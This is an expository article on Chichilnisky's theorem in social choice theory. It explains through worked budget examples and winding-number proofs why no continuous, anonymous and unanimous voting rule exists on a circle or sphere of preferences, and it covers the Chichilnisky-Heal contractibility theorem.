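# Chichilnisky's Theorem and the Continuity of Voting Rules

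## Background: preferences as directions and voting rules as maps

Chichilnisky's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one collective preference. Graciela Chichilnisky, an economist at Columbia University, published it in papers from 1979 and 1980. It shows that when voters' preferences can point in any direction, no method of combining them can be continuous, treat voters equally and respect unanimous opinion all at once. Chichilnisky proved it using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies what stays the same when a shape stretches or bends without tearing.

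### Choice spaces and preference directions

If a city sets one budget for schools and one for roads, each between zero and 100 million dollars a year, every possible policy is a point in a square, with school spending on the horizontal axis and road spending on the vertical axis. This square is the choice space. With three issues the choice space is a cube, and with more it is a higher-dimensional cube. *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (Chichilnisky 1986) also allows a ball, or any shape that deforms smoothly into a cube or a ball.

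A resident's preference ranks these points from better to worse. Economists often write such a ranking as a utility function, a formula that gives better policies higher numbers. Suppose a resident named Ana has the utility function U = 3s + 4r, where s is spending on schools and r is spending on roads, both in millions. The gradient of U is the list of its rates of change along each axis, here (3, 4). Drawn as an arrow on the square, it points in the direction in which utility rises fastest. It is perpendicular to Ana's indifference curves, the lines of policies she ranks equally. These curves are parallel straight lines because 4 million more for schools is always worth as much to her as 3 million more for roads.

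The arrow (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the normalised gradient (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. This is Ana's preference direction.

Normalising the gradient keeps her ranking but discards the intensity of her preferences. The formula 30s + 40r ranks every pair of policies as U does, but its gradient is ten times as long. The exponential of U also gives the same ranking, and its gradient grows enormously across the square while its direction stays the same. In general, replacing U by f(U), where f has a positive slope everywhere, multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which cancels when we divide by length. Lauwers (1999) points out in *Topological Social Choice* that the aggregation therefore uses only ordinal information, meaning which policies each person prefers, without measuring how strongly or comparing strength between people.

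Two reasons support the restriction. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, argued that votes record comparisons between alternatives, not how strongly voters feel about them. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 work founded the modern field, had a more sceptical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he thought that even if someone could measure strength of preference, there would be no fact about how much of Ana's satisfaction makes up for a given loss to her neighbour.

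The sum of two utility functions is always another utility function, but under this restriction the sum of two preferences may not be a preference, because opposite arrows of length one cancel to zero, which has no direction. (A gradient that is zero everywhere represents total indifference, the preference that ranks all policies equal, and Chichilnisky's framework excludes it.) Chichilnisky (1983), in *Social choice and game theory*, traced the whole difficulty to this contrast between spaces of utility functions and spaces of ordinal preferences.

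Ana's arrow is the same at every point of the square. Other residents may care less about schools as the city spends more on them. Their arrows change direction from one policy to another, so a field of arrows, one at each point, describes each preference. In the usual framework, the arrows vary smoothly and never vanish. This excludes residents whose ideal budget lies inside the square, because the gradient is zero there.

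A preference with the same direction everywhere, like Ana's, is called a linear preference, and a single arrow can describe it. If the arrow has length one and starts at the centre of a circle of radius one, its tip lies on the circle. Angles are measured anticlockwise from due east. An arrow at 0° means the resident wants more money for schools and doesn't care about roads, 90° means more for roads alone, 180° means cuts to schools, and 225° means equal cuts to both. Ana's arrow is at about 53°. Every angle represents a possible preference, so the linear preferences on two issues form a circle. Baigent's *Harmless Homotopic Dictators* gives this construction in its plainest form. With three issues, the tips of the arrows form the surface of a ball, and with more issues they form a sphere of higher dimension.

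Chichilnisky (1982), in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, showed that her result holds even when every voter has a linear preference. A circle or sphere of preferences also arises without budgets. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, starts from rankings of a finite list, with ties allowed and total indifference excluded, and finds that they also form a sphere. For three candidates the sphere is a circle, where the six strict rankings are arcs and the six rankings with one tie are the points where neighbouring arcs meet.

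### Profiles, rules and what to ask of them

A profile is a list of preferences, one for each voter. An aggregation rule is a map that turns each profile into one social preference. In Chichilnisky's framework, the social preference is the same kind of object as the voters' preferences, so if residents have linear preferences, the rule takes a list of arrows and returns one arrow for the city. With two voters, a profile is a pair of points on a circle, and all such pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. One voter's angle gives the position around the ring, and the other's gives the position around the tube.

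Three conditions on rules recur throughout the literature. Let Ben's arrow be at 0° and Carla's at 90°.

- Anonymity: the result stays the same when voters swap preferences. If Ben takes Carla's arrow and she takes his, the city's arrow does not move.
- Unanimity: if all voters have the same preference, society has it too. If Ben and Carla both point to 45°, so does the city.
- The Pareto condition: if every voter prefers policy a to policy b, so does society. With Ben at 0° and Carla at 90°, the city's arrow must lie somewhere from 0° to 90°.

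A resident with a linear preference favours a change in policy exactly when the change makes an angle of less than 90° with her arrow. In the last example, Ben and Carla would therefore both favour a change in the direction 20°. If the city's arrow were at 120°, that change would be 100° away from it and would count as a change for the worse, even though both residents favour it. Baigent shows that, for two voters, the Pareto condition amounts to requiring that the social direction lie on the shorter arc between their arrows. If the arrows are exactly opposite, no change pleases both voters and the condition imposes no restriction. If the arrows coincide, the arc is a single point, so any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition also satisfies unanimity.

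Lauwers gives simple rules that satisfy some of the conditions but not others. A rule that always returns due north is anonymous, but it ignores unanimous opinion. A second rule writes each arrow as an angle from 0° up to 360° and takes the average. It is anonymous and unanimous, but it violates the Pareto condition badly. If Ben is at 10° and Carla is at 359°, both close to due east, the average is 184.5°, close to due west. Both residents want more money for schools, but the result is a cut.

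One of his examples is a weighted sum for two voters. Let d be the straight-line distance between the tips of the two arrows, which is 0 when they coincide and 2 when they are opposite. The rule multiplies the first voter's arrow by d and the second's by 2 − d, adds the results and rescales the total to length one. The total is never zero, because the arrows can cancel only when they are opposite, and the second arrow then has no weight. This rule satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator, but it is not anonymous. With Ben as first voter at 0° and Carla as second at 90°, the city's arrow is at 22.5°; if they swap preferences, it moves to 67.5°.

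All of this assumes a finite number of voters. For infinitely many voters, *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) constructs continuous, non-dictatorial rules that satisfy the Pareto condition, although these rules are limits of dictatorial ones.

### Continuity and the choice of topology

Continuity means that small enough changes in the profile produce only small changes in the result. More exactly, a rule is continuous at a profile if for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that moving each voter's arrow by less than δ moves the city's arrow by less than ε. A rule is continuous if this holds at every profile. Averaging the angles is not continuous. If Ben's arrow stays at 10° and Carla's turns two degrees, from 359° to 1°, the average drops from 184.5° to 5.5°, almost reversing city policy.

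The argument for requiring continuity is that nobody can report or observe a preference with perfect precision. Lauwers thinks it natural to ask that collective choice not be unduly sensitive to such errors.

The definition of continuity depends on what counts as close. On the circle, the obvious measure is the distance between the tips of two arrows. For preferences whose arrows vary from policy to policy, Lauwers measures the distance between two preferences as the largest distance between their arrows at any one policy. Two profiles are close if each voter's preference in the first is close to the same voter's preference in the second. Mathematicians call a notion of closeness on a set a topology, and a rule can be continuous under one topology and discontinuous under another.

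As an extreme case, suppose that any two different preferences, however alike, lie at distance 1 from each other. This gives the discrete topology. If δ is one half, the only way to move a preference by less than δ is to leave it unchanged, so the result does not change either. Every map is therefore continuous under the discrete topology, including the average of angles. Baigent and Huang (1990) concluded in *Topological Social Choice* that Chichilnisky's theorem could not hold for all topologies, and that its statement must therefore restrict which ones are admissible.

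Which topology is right depends partly on what people are choosing. Lauwers finds the discrete topology natural for a contest between a few candidates, where two rankings are either the same or plainly different. It is less natural for budgets, where no one can distinguish an arrow at 40° from one at 40.001°. Baigent and Huang doubted that anyone could single out one topology as the natural measure of closeness between preferences. For finite lists of alternatives, they preferred an older measure, a count of how far two rankings disagree. According to Lauwers, Chichilnisky and the economist Geoffrey Heal observed that their results require only the ordinary notion of distance on the linear preferences.

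### Contractible spaces and degree

A space is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its own points without any point leaving the space on the way. Formally, there is a continuous map d(y, t), with t running from 0 to 1, such that d(y, 0) = y for every point y and d(y, 1) is the same point for every y.

A disc is contractible because all its points can slide straight to the centre, arriving together. The same method works for the square of city budgets and any other convex shape. It does not work for a circle, because the centre is not part of the circle and the points would have to travel along the rim. If they all take the shorter way to due east, neighbours on either side of due west move in opposite directions and the rim tears between them. Removing the single point at due west leaves an arc with open ends, which shrinks to due east without tearing. In the city, this would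 mean that no resident wants cuts to schools and nothing else. Lauwers reports that Heal interpreted the missing point as a limited agreement among voters not to move in that direction.

The proof that every scheme fails on the full circle, not just this one, uses the degree of a map, which is the net number of times the map wraps the circle around itself. Suppose Carla's arrow makes one full anticlockwise turn while all other voters keep theirs still. If the city's arrow matches hers, it goes round once and the degree is 1. If its angle is always twice hers, it goes round twice and the degree is 2. If it stays fixed, or swings out and comes back the same way, the degree is 0. If it goes round once clockwise, the degree is −1. The degree is always a whole number because Carla's arrow ends where it started, so the city's must too.

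The net winding of a map can change only gradually under a continuous deformation, but it is always a whole number, so the degree stays the same throughout. The circle is therefore not contractible, because shrinking it to a point would deform the map that leaves every point in place, which has degree 1, into a map that sends every point to the same point, which has degree 0. Maps from a sphere to itself also have a degree, and the same argument shows that no sphere is contractible.

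Degree is a coarse measure of influence. If Ben is a dictator, the city's arrow has degree 1 as his arrow turns and degree 0 as Carla's turns. The weighted sum with Ben as first voter has the same two degrees, even though Carla has some influence under it. If Ben's arrow stays at 0° while Carla's makes a full turn, the city's arrow swings as far as 30° towards hers and returns to 0° when hers is directly opposite Ben's. It then swings 30° the other way and returns again, so its net winding is zero.

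### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, from 1951, is older and better known than Chichilnisky's. It applies when a finite number of people each rank at least three alternatives, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it with five conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of rankings (universal domain) and always produce a complete ranking without cycles (ordering). If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so must society (the weak Pareto principle). The social ranking of x against y must depend only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). There must be no person whose strict preferences always become society's (non-dictatorship). Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair of alternatives fails only on ordering. If three voters rank three candidates ABC, BCA and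 CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Taken together, Chichilnisky's conditions are neither stronger nor weaker than Arrow's. Anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship. For example, the weighted sum has no dictator but still treats Ben and Carla differently. Unanimity is weaker than the Pareto condition because it applies only when voters agree about everything, while the Pareto condition applies to any pair of policies on which they agree.

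The largest difference is that continuity replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives. Both conditions relate the results at different profiles. Independence does so when each voter ranks a given pair the same way in both profiles, however much their other opinions differ, and continuity does so when the profiles are close as a whole. Neither condition implies the other, a point Lauwers credits to Chichilnisky.

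The weighted sum is continuous, but it violates independence. Suppose moving from policy b to policy a is a change in the direction 115°, with somewhat less for schools and much more for roads. Ben, at 0°, prefers b, and Carla, at 90°, prefers a. The city's arrow is at 22.5°, which is 92.5° from the direction of the change, so the city ranks b higher. If Carla's arrow turns to 60°, she still prefers a and Ben still prefers b, but the city's arrow moves to 30°, which is only 85° from the change, so the city ranks a higher. The city's ranking of a and b has changed although neither resident's has.

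Some critics have doubted whether any such tie between profiles is reasonable. In a 1952 discussion of Arrow's book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Ian Little objected that when tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering but have no reason to demand that it correspond to the old one in any particular way. He wrote this decades before Chichilnisky's work, but the objection also applies to continuity.

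## What Chichilnisky's theorem says and how it is proved

The obvious way to combine arrows is to add them, and the normalised sum then rescales the total to length one. For any two arrows that are not exactly opposite, it gives the direction halfway between them along the shorter arc. With Ben at 0° and Carla at 90°, that is 45°. The rule is anonymous, since the order of addition makes no difference. It also satisfies unanimity and the Pareto condition at every profile where the arrows do not cancel.

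Suppose Ben stays at 0° and Carla's arrow is at 179°, so she wants almost the opposite of what he wants. The rule gives 89.5°, which means more money for roads. If her arrow turns to 181°, the rule gives 270.5°, which means cuts to roads. At 180° the two arrows cancel and the rule is undefined. Choosing a result for 180° would not make the rule continuous, because no arrow is close to both 89.5° and 270.5°.

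The jump comes from the rescaling. Before rescaling, the total is an arrow of length 0.017 that points almost due north when Carla is at 179° and almost due south when she is at 181°. These two totals are close together, but stretching them to length one magnifies the difference 57 times. Adding voters doesn't prevent such jumps. Three arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° also cancel, and moving the first to 1° gives a result of 90.5°, while moving it to 359° gives 269.5°.

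A more ingenious rule might seem able to avoid such jumps. Chichilnisky proved that none can, unless it gives up anonymity or unanimity.

### The statement

When there are at least two issues, the linear preferences form a circle or a sphere, S. For n voters, where n is at least two, a rule F assigns one point of S to each list of n points of S. In Lauwers's formulation, the theorem is that no such F is continuous, anonymous and unanimous at once.

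The rule must give a result at every profile, which already excludes the normalised sum. Otherwise, F can take any form, such as a formula, a table, or a procedure with many rounds. The theorem does not assume the Pareto condition or Arrow's independence condition. Since the Pareto condition implies unanimity, requiring it too would only make a suitable rule harder to find.

The theorem requires at least two issues. If the city had only a school budget to set, a resident could want more or less, and the "sphere" of preferences would consist of two separate points. Majority voting, with ties counting as "less", would then be anonymous and unanimous, and it would be continuous because no preference could change by a small amount.

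### Two voters and two issues

The case of two voters and two issues has a proof that fits on a drawing of a square. Chichilnisky used it in her 1983 exposition, and a version appears in Huang (2009), *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*

Each point of a square represents a profile if the horizontal axis shows Ben's angle and the vertical axis shows Carla's, both from 0° to 360°. Because 0° and 360° are the same direction, matching points on the left and right edges represent the same profile, and so do matching points on the top and bottom edges. Gluing each pair of edges together turns the square into the torus described earlier. All four corners represent the same profile, in which both arrows point due east.

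Now suppose that a rule F satisfies all three conditions.

1. Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, Ben and Carla turn together through one full anticlockwise turn. By unanimity the city's arrow coincides with theirs all the way, so it winds exactly once.
2. Along the bottom edge, Carla stays at 0° while Ben makes a full turn. The city's arrow ends where it began, so it winds a whole number of times. Call this number k.
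3. Along the right edge, Ben stays at 0° while Carla makes a full turn. By anonymity the city's arrow takes the same positions as it did along the bottom edge, so it again winds k times. Going along the bottom edge and then up the right edge therefore gives 2k windings, an even number.
4. This bent path has a corner at the bottom right of the square. Pull the corner in a straight line to the centre of the square, keeping the two ends of the path where they are. The path gradually straightens into the diagonal. Each path on the way starts and ends with both arrows pointing due east, so the city's arrow always winds a whole number of times. Since F is continuous, that number cannot jump from one value to another, so it must be the same at the end as at the start.

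Hence 2k = 1, which no whole number k satisfies. The assumption that F exists was false.

Under the normalised sum, the city's arrow turns from 0° to 90° as Ben's turns from 0° to 180° with Carla's fixed at 0°. It then jumps to 270° and turns on to 360° as Ben's arrow completes its turn. Apart from the jump, the city's arrow has made half a turn. It makes another half turn when Carla's arrow goes round, and the two halves add up to the one full turn that unanimity requires. Two equal voters would each have to contribute half a turn, but under a continuous rule each contributes a whole number of turns. On the square, the profiles where the arrows cancel include a straight line from the middle of the bottom edge to the middle of the right edge. This line separates the bottom right corner from the diagonal, so the corner cannot move to the centre without crossing it.

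Lauwers mentions another view of the same proof, which he credits to Candeal and Induráin. An anonymous rule depends only on which two arrows are present, not on who holds which, so we can fold the square along its diagonal and keep one triangle. Gluing the triangle's two short sides together, as anonymity requires, produces a Möbius strip, the band with a half twist that has only one edge. That edge is the diagonal, and it runs twice around the strip before it closes. Any continuous map from the strip to a circle therefore winds an even number of times along the edge, but unanimity requires it to wind once.

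Chichilnisky's first paper on the subject, *On fixed point theorems and social choice paradoxes* (1979), used a different approach. Its main result is that, for two voters and two issues, a rule of the forbidden kind exists if and only if some continuous map from a disc to itself moves every point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which economists already used to prove that markets have equilibria, shows that no such map exists, so no such rule exists either.

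We can stretch the lower triangle of the square into a disc whose boundary consists of the diagonal and two edges of the square. On this boundary, a rule can meet all three conditions by returning the common arrow on the diagonal and due east along both edges. But the rule can't be extended continuously to the interior, because the city's arrow winds once around the boundary, and a continuous map from the boundary to a circle extends over the whole disc only if its winding is zero. If an extension did exist here, there would also be a continuous map that sends every point of a disc to its rim and leaves each rim point in place. Following that map with a half turn would move every point of the disc, which contradicts Brouwer's theorem.

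### Any number of voters

With more voters, it helps to define each voter's degree as the net number of full turns the city's arrow makes when that voter's arrow makes one full turn and the others stay still. The degree is the same wherever the other arrows point, because moving them only deforms the map continuously.

If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the voters' degrees under a continuous rule F, and D is the degree when all voters turn together, then

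D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

On the circle, we can show this by changing when the voters turn. Let all voters start at 0° and make one full turn each, one after another. The city's arrow winds d₁ times, then d₂ times, and so on, for a total of d₁ + … + dₙ. Now let the turns gradually overlap until all voters start and finish together. Every voter still begins and ends at 0° throughout this change, so the city's arrow always winds a whole number of times, and that number stays the same because the change is gradual. When all voters turn together, the arrow winds D times, so D = d₁ + … + dₙ.

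With three or more issues, a voter's arrow moves over a sphere, so one trip around a circle no longer covers all her possible preferences. Lauwers instead uses a homotopy group, which classifies the ways of wrapping a sphere over a given space. For the sphere, this group is the integers under addition. For profiles of n voters, its elements are lists of n integers, one per voter. All voters moving together corresponds to (1, 1, …, 1), which is the sum of (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. A continuous rule maps these lists to integers and preserves addition, and the formula follows.

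Unanimity makes D equal to 1, and anonymity makes every voter's degree the same whole number d. Therefore 1 = nd, which is impossible when n is 2 or more, and this proves the theorem.

Instead of full anonymity, the proof needs only that the result stays the same when voters seated around a table each pass their preference to the next person. This condition is weaker than anonymity, which also requires the result to stay the same when two voters swap preferences and the rest keep theirs. The weaker condition still makes all the degrees equal, so it still conflicts with the other two conditions.

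The theorem also holds under a much weaker form of unanimity. Lauwers proves that two continuous maps from a sphere to itself have the same degree if they never send a point to opposite places. This applies to the map that leaves every arrow unchanged and the map that takes the voters' shared arrow to the rule's result. If the result is never the exact reverse of what everyone wants, then D is still 1, and the voters' degrees cannot all be equal. So every continuous and anonymous rule gives some unanimous electorate the exact opposite of its preference, and the theorem would still apply if the city only had to come close to a unanimous opinion.

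### Rules that meet two of the conditions

Any two of the conditions can hold together. The constant rule, the average of angles and Lauwers's weighted sum, all from the background section, each violate only one condition. The table gives the degrees of these rules for two issues and adds two more rules, the last with a third voter, Dan.

| Rule | Voters' degrees | Degree when all turn together | Condition violated |
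|---|---|---|---|
| Always due north | 0, 0 | 0 | Unanimity |
| Ben's angle plus Carla's | 1, 1 | 2 | Unanimity |
| Average of angles | None: half a turn each, then a jump | 1 | Continuity |
| Weighted sum, Ben first | 1, 0 | 1 | Anonymity |
| Ben's angle plus Carla's minus Dan's | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | Anonymity |

Adding the angles treats both voters equally and changes smoothly with each voter's arrow, but it is not unanimous. If both voters are at 45°, the city's arrow is at 90°. If both are at 180°, the city's arrow is at 0°, which is the reversal that must occur somewhere. The rule with Dan is unanimous because, when all three angles are equal, one cancels another and leaves the shared angle. Dan's degree is −1, so when his arrow turns anticlockwise, the city's turns clockwise.

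The weighted sum avoids the jump described at the start of this section. If Ben is the first voter and his arrow is at 0°, the city's arrow stays within a thousandth of a degree of due east as Carla's turns from 179° to 181°. When the two voters are almost opposed, whichever of them is first gets their way.

Lauwers points out that a voter whose degree is not zero can obtain any result, whatever the others' preferences are, by choosing a suitable arrow to report. This is because a map that misses even one point of the sphere has degree zero. Under a continuous and unanimous rule the degrees add up to 1, so at least one voter has a nonzero degree. For example, if Carla's arrow is at 90°, Ben can bring about cuts to roads under the weighted sum by reporting 270°, since the two arrows are then opposite and hers has no weight.

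### From linear preferences to all smooth preferences

Few residents have preferences that point the same way at every possible budget, so a rule for a real city would also have to accept curved preferences, whose arrows change from policy to policy. Allowing this larger set of preferences does not make a good rule possible.

Suppose that a rule G accepts all smooth preferences without satiation, meaning those whose gradient never vanishes, and returns a preference of the same kind. Suppose also that G is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. We fix one policy in the interior of the square, say 50 million dollars for schools and 50 million for roads, and consider only profiles in which every voter has a linear preference. For each of these profiles, G returns a social preference, which may be curved, and we use only its arrow at the chosen policy. This gives a new rule, F, which takes a list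 of arrows and returns one arrow.

F has all three properties. If voters swap preferences, G returns the same social preference, so its arrow at the chosen policy is the same. If all voters have the same linear preference, G returns that preference, whose arrow is the same at every policy. F is also continuous, because the distance between two preferences is the largest distance between their arrows at any policy. So when the social preference changes by less than ε, its arrow at the chosen policy also changes by less than ε. But by the theorem for linear preferences, no such F exists, so G cannot exist either.

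If no good rule exists for linear preferences, none exists for all preferences, because a rule for all preferences has to work for the linear ones too. But as Huang points out, linear preferences make up a negligible part of all preferences, so a good rule for them would not show that one exists in general.

This argument uses only society's arrow at a single policy, so it does not need the requirement that the arrows at different policies fit together into one consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem depends on that requirement, since majority voting on pairs fails only because it produces cycles. Chichilnisky's result applies even to a city that has a budget and wants to know only which way to change it next.

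The argument assumes that society has an arrow at the chosen policy. Chichilnisky made this condition explicit in a 1982 paper, where she also proved a second theorem for social preferences whose gradient may vanish in the interior of the choice space.

### What has to be smooth

Discussions of the theorem often fail to distinguish between three assumptions: that people's preferences are smooth, that the rule is continuous, and that the rule is differentiable.

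Chichilnisky's 1980 model assumes smooth individual preferences, with arrows that vary differentiably from policy to policy. The proof uses only linear preferences, whose arrows are the same at every policy. Allowing residents to have kinked or irregular preferences as well would not avoid the impossibility, because the rule would still have to handle profiles in which everyone's preference is linear. Allowing the social preference to be kinked would matter more, because it might then have no arrow at the chosen policy.

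Continuity of the rule is indispensable. Without it the theorem is false, as the average of angles shows.

The theorem does not require the rule to be differentiable, which would mean that the city's arrow has a definite rate of change as each voter's arrow turns, as well as moving without jumps. Consider a rule that starts from Ben's arrow and turns towards Carla's. If the angle between them is at most 90°, the city's arrow turns by half that angle. If the angle is larger, it turns by half the difference between the angle and 180°. With Ben at 0°, the result is 40° when Carla is at 80°, 30° when she is at 120°, and 0° when she is at 180°. The rule is continuous, but it is not differentiable at 90°, because as Carla's arrow passes that point, the city's arrow abruptly switches from turning towards hers to turning back towards Ben's.

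This rule satisfies the Pareto condition, and it treats the two voters alike as long as their arrows are no more than 90° apart. Beyond 90°, it favours Ben. If he and Carla swap preferences when they are at 0° and 120°, the result moves from 30° to 90°. If the proof applied only to differentiable rules, a more elaborate rule with kinks might still remove the inequality. The winding argument rules this out, because counting how often an arrow goes round requires only that the arrow not jump.

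Some popular proofs assume that the rule is differentiable, which is stronger than continuity. One can then compute a voter's degree by adding up, over a full turn of her arrow, the rate at which the city's arrow moves in response. Chichilnisky assumed a smooth rule in one illustration in her 1983 exposition, so that the profiles leading to a given result would form a smooth curve on the torus. These assumptions make the calculation and the drawing easier, but the proofs on the square and with the degree formula do not need them.

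### Earlier work on continuous means

Mathematicians had studied the same problem decades earlier, without reference to voting. They defined a mean as a continuous map that takes n points of a space to one point, does not depend on the order of the points, and returns p when all n points are p. These conditions are the same as continuity, anonymity and unanimity. On a line or a disc, the ordinary average is a mean. A circle has no mean, so no continuous formula can average times of day. The midpoint of 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. should be midnight, but noon and midnight are equally good midpoints of 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

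Georg Aumann, a German mathematician (not the game theorist Robert Aumann), proved in 1943 that the circle has no mean for any n ≥ 2. According to Lauwers, the Swiss mathematician Beno Eckmann proved the link between means and contractibility for a large class of spaces in *Räume mit Mittelbildungen* ("Spaces with Means", 1954), before Chichilnisky and Heal established it in social choice.

Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2017), in *Solving the Social Choice Problem Under Equality Constraints*, list Aumann, Eckmann and Chichilnisky among those who studied the problem independently. In their own version, a point represents the alternative a person likes best rather than a direction of change, but the mathematics is the same. For example, if residents around a circular lake each name a spot on the shore for a pier, no continuous and anonymous rule for choosing the site will always pick the spot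 that everyone names when they all agree.

Chichilnisky's contribution was to treat the points as preferences and the mean as a voting rule. Her 1979 paper dealt with two voters and two issues. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) notes that the result extends easily to spheres of higher dimension and any finite number of voters. In 1980 Chichilnisky traced the paradox to the shape of the space of ordinal preferences and gave a general proof for smooth preferences. The 1982 paper discussed how her conditions relate to Arrow's.

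## The view that voting rules must be continuous and preferences must be limited

No voting rule satisfies continuity, anonymity and unanimity on a full circle or sphere of preferences, so anyone who wants a rule has to give something up. Chichilnisky and Heal keep all three conditions and drop the assumption that residents may want change in any direction. They must then determine how much the range of preferences has to narrow before such a rule exists.

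### The argument from measurement error

Suppose the city learns its residents' arrows from a questionnaire that is accurate to within 2°. Ben's arrow is at 0° and Carla's true arrow is at 179°, so the questionnaire may put hers anywhere from 177° to 181°. Under the normalised sum, the city's arrow will then be close to either due north or due south, and the clerks cannot tell whether residents want more money for roads or less. A more accurate questionnaire makes such cases rarer, but only a perfect one would eliminate them. If the two arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that they lie within 2° of opposite is 1 in 90, and the chance that they lie within 0.2° is 1 in 900.

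In her 1983 exposition, Chichilnisky defended continuity on these grounds and described it as a kind of structural stability, a notion she took from mathematical physics and biology. The argument is about budgets and similar choices. In *Social Choice with Infinite Populations*, she and Heal wrote that their conditions best suit the Euclidean choice spaces of economic theory, whereas economists have mostly applied Arrow's conditions to discrete sets of options.

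Continuity alone gives only weak protection against measurement error. A continuous rule can still swing the city's arrow from north to south while Carla's turns through a millionth of a degree, and such a rule would be no use to the clerks. But on a circle, continuity does guarantee that some level of accuracy is good enough. If the clerks can tolerate an error of 5° in the result, there is a single accuracy for the questionnaire that keeps them within 5° at every profile. Continuity is a minimum demand because under a discontinuous rule there may be no such accuracy.

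Even this minimum excludes some familiar rules. Suppose that there are at least three voters and that the city must adopt any preference that more than half of them share exactly. If Carla's arrow makes a full turn while everyone else's stays at 0°, the city's arrow also stays at 0°, so her degree is zero. The same is true of every other voter, so the degrees add up to zero. But the city must also adopt any unanimous preference, which requires the degrees to add up to 1. So no continuous rule on the circle can always follow the majority, even one that treats voters unequally. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (Samaga, 2018) extends this argument to the non-contractible spaces in a broad class, and shows that every contractible space in the class has a continuous majority rule.

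The economist Duncan Black had already limited preferences in 1948 to make majority voting work. He allowed only single-peaked rankings, in which options become less appealing the further they lie on either side of a favourite. Chichilnisky and Heal looked for the limit that is just strong enough for a voting rule to meet their three conditions.

### The contractibility theorem

In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1983) found that the limit on preferences is contractibility. With P as the set of preferences that residents may hold, the full theorem is as follows.

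Let P be a connected, parafinite CW complex. Then P has a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule for every number of voters if and only if P is contractible.

A CW complex is a space we can build in stages from pieces called cells. We start with separate points, then attach line segments by their ends, discs by their rims, balls by their surfaces, and so on. A circle, for example, consists of one point and one segment with both ends attached to that point. "Parafinite" means that there are finitely many cells in each dimension, although there may be infinitely many dimensions. The theorem also has a version for preference spaces made of separate pieces, which matters for single-issue voters.

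*Topological aggregation of preferences* (Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin, 1994) calls the regularity condition mild, since all the usual curved surfaces and polyhedra satisfy it. The theorem fails without it. One of Lauwers's examples is the set of rational numbers, with the ordinary average as the rule. An average of rational numbers is rational, so the rule works for any number of voters. But the set is not contractible, because a point cannot move continuously from one rational number to another without passing through irrational ones.

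Whether a space is contractible depends on its topology. Under the discrete topology, no path joins two different preferences, so the space is not connected and the theorem as stated does not apply. In this section, the distance between two linear preferences is the distance between the tips of their arrows, unless another topology is specified.

### Averaging and projecting back

One half of the theorem is that a contractible space has a rule for every number of voters. If P is convex, the average of any list of its points lies in P, so averaging is such a rule.

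If P is not convex, we can place it in a Euclidean space, perhaps one of very high dimension, and take its convex hull K, the smallest convex set that contains it. The average of points in P lies in K but may lie outside P. To bring it back we need a retraction, which is a continuous map r from K to P that leaves every point of P where it is. The rule for n voters is then

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = r((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n).

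This rule is continuous because averaging and r are both continuous, and it is anonymous because the order of addition does not matter. It is also unanimous because if all voters have the preference p, their average is p, and r maps p to itself.

The retraction exists because P is contractible. K consists of P and some extra cells, and we can define r on these cells one at a time, starting with those of lowest dimension. Suppose an extra cell is a disc and r is already defined on its rim. Then r maps the rim to a loop in P, which can shrink to a point without leaving P because P is contractible. We extend r to the disc by sending smaller circles to later stages of the shrinking and the centre to the final point. If P is the whole circle of preferences, K is a disc and the loop around its rim cannot shrink to a point within P, so the construction fails at this step.

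Candeal and colleagues use the same construction for a continuum of voters, each too small to affect the result alone. They replace the average with an integral and reach the same condition on P.

### Why a hole rules out a rule

The other half of the theorem is that a space with a rule for every number of voters must be contractible. The proof generalises the turn-counting argument for the circle.

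We choose a starting preference in P and consider loops that begin and end there. Two loops count as the same if we can deform one into the other without leaving P. We add two loops by travelling along one and then the other, and a loop that can shrink to a point counts as zero. On the circle, this gives the integers, with each loop corresponding to its net number of turns.

Suppose P has a rule for n voters, and let g be any loop. If one voter's preference travels along g while the others stay at the starting preference, the social preference travels along some loop a. By anonymity, a is the same whichever voter moves. If all voters travel along g together, the social preference also travels along g, by unanimity. As with turns on the circle, moving the voters together amounts to moving them one after another, so g = na and g is divisible by n. If g is a single turn of the circle, this gives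 1 = na, the equation that proved Chichilnisky's theorem.

If there is a rule for every n, then every loop is divisible by every n. The order in which voters travel makes no difference, so addition of loops is commutative. With finitely many cells in each dimension, we can then describe each loop by a finite list of entries, by a standard result. Some entries are ordinary whole numbers, and others are remainders modulo some number m, which go back to 0 on reaching m. The only whole number divisible by every n is 0. Each remainder modulo m is also 0, because divisibility by m makes it m times another remainder. So every entry is 0, and every loop can shrink to a point.

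The same argument applies to spheres in place of loops, one dimension at a time. So P has no holes of any dimension, and J. H. C. Whitehead proved in 1949 that a connected CW complex without holes is contractible. Lauwers mentions a space outside this class, the double comb, that has no holes in this sense but is not contractible.

### One fixed number of voters

A city has a fixed number of residents, so it may need a rule only for that number. The argument from divisibility is weaker when n is fixed. With two voters, it requires only that every loop be twice some loop. Loops that add like remainders modulo 3 pass this test, since 1 is 2 + 2 and 2 is 1 + 1.

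*On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) closed this gap for connected complexes with finitely many cells in total. If such a space has a rule for even one number of voters greater than 1, it is contractible and therefore has rules for every number of voters.

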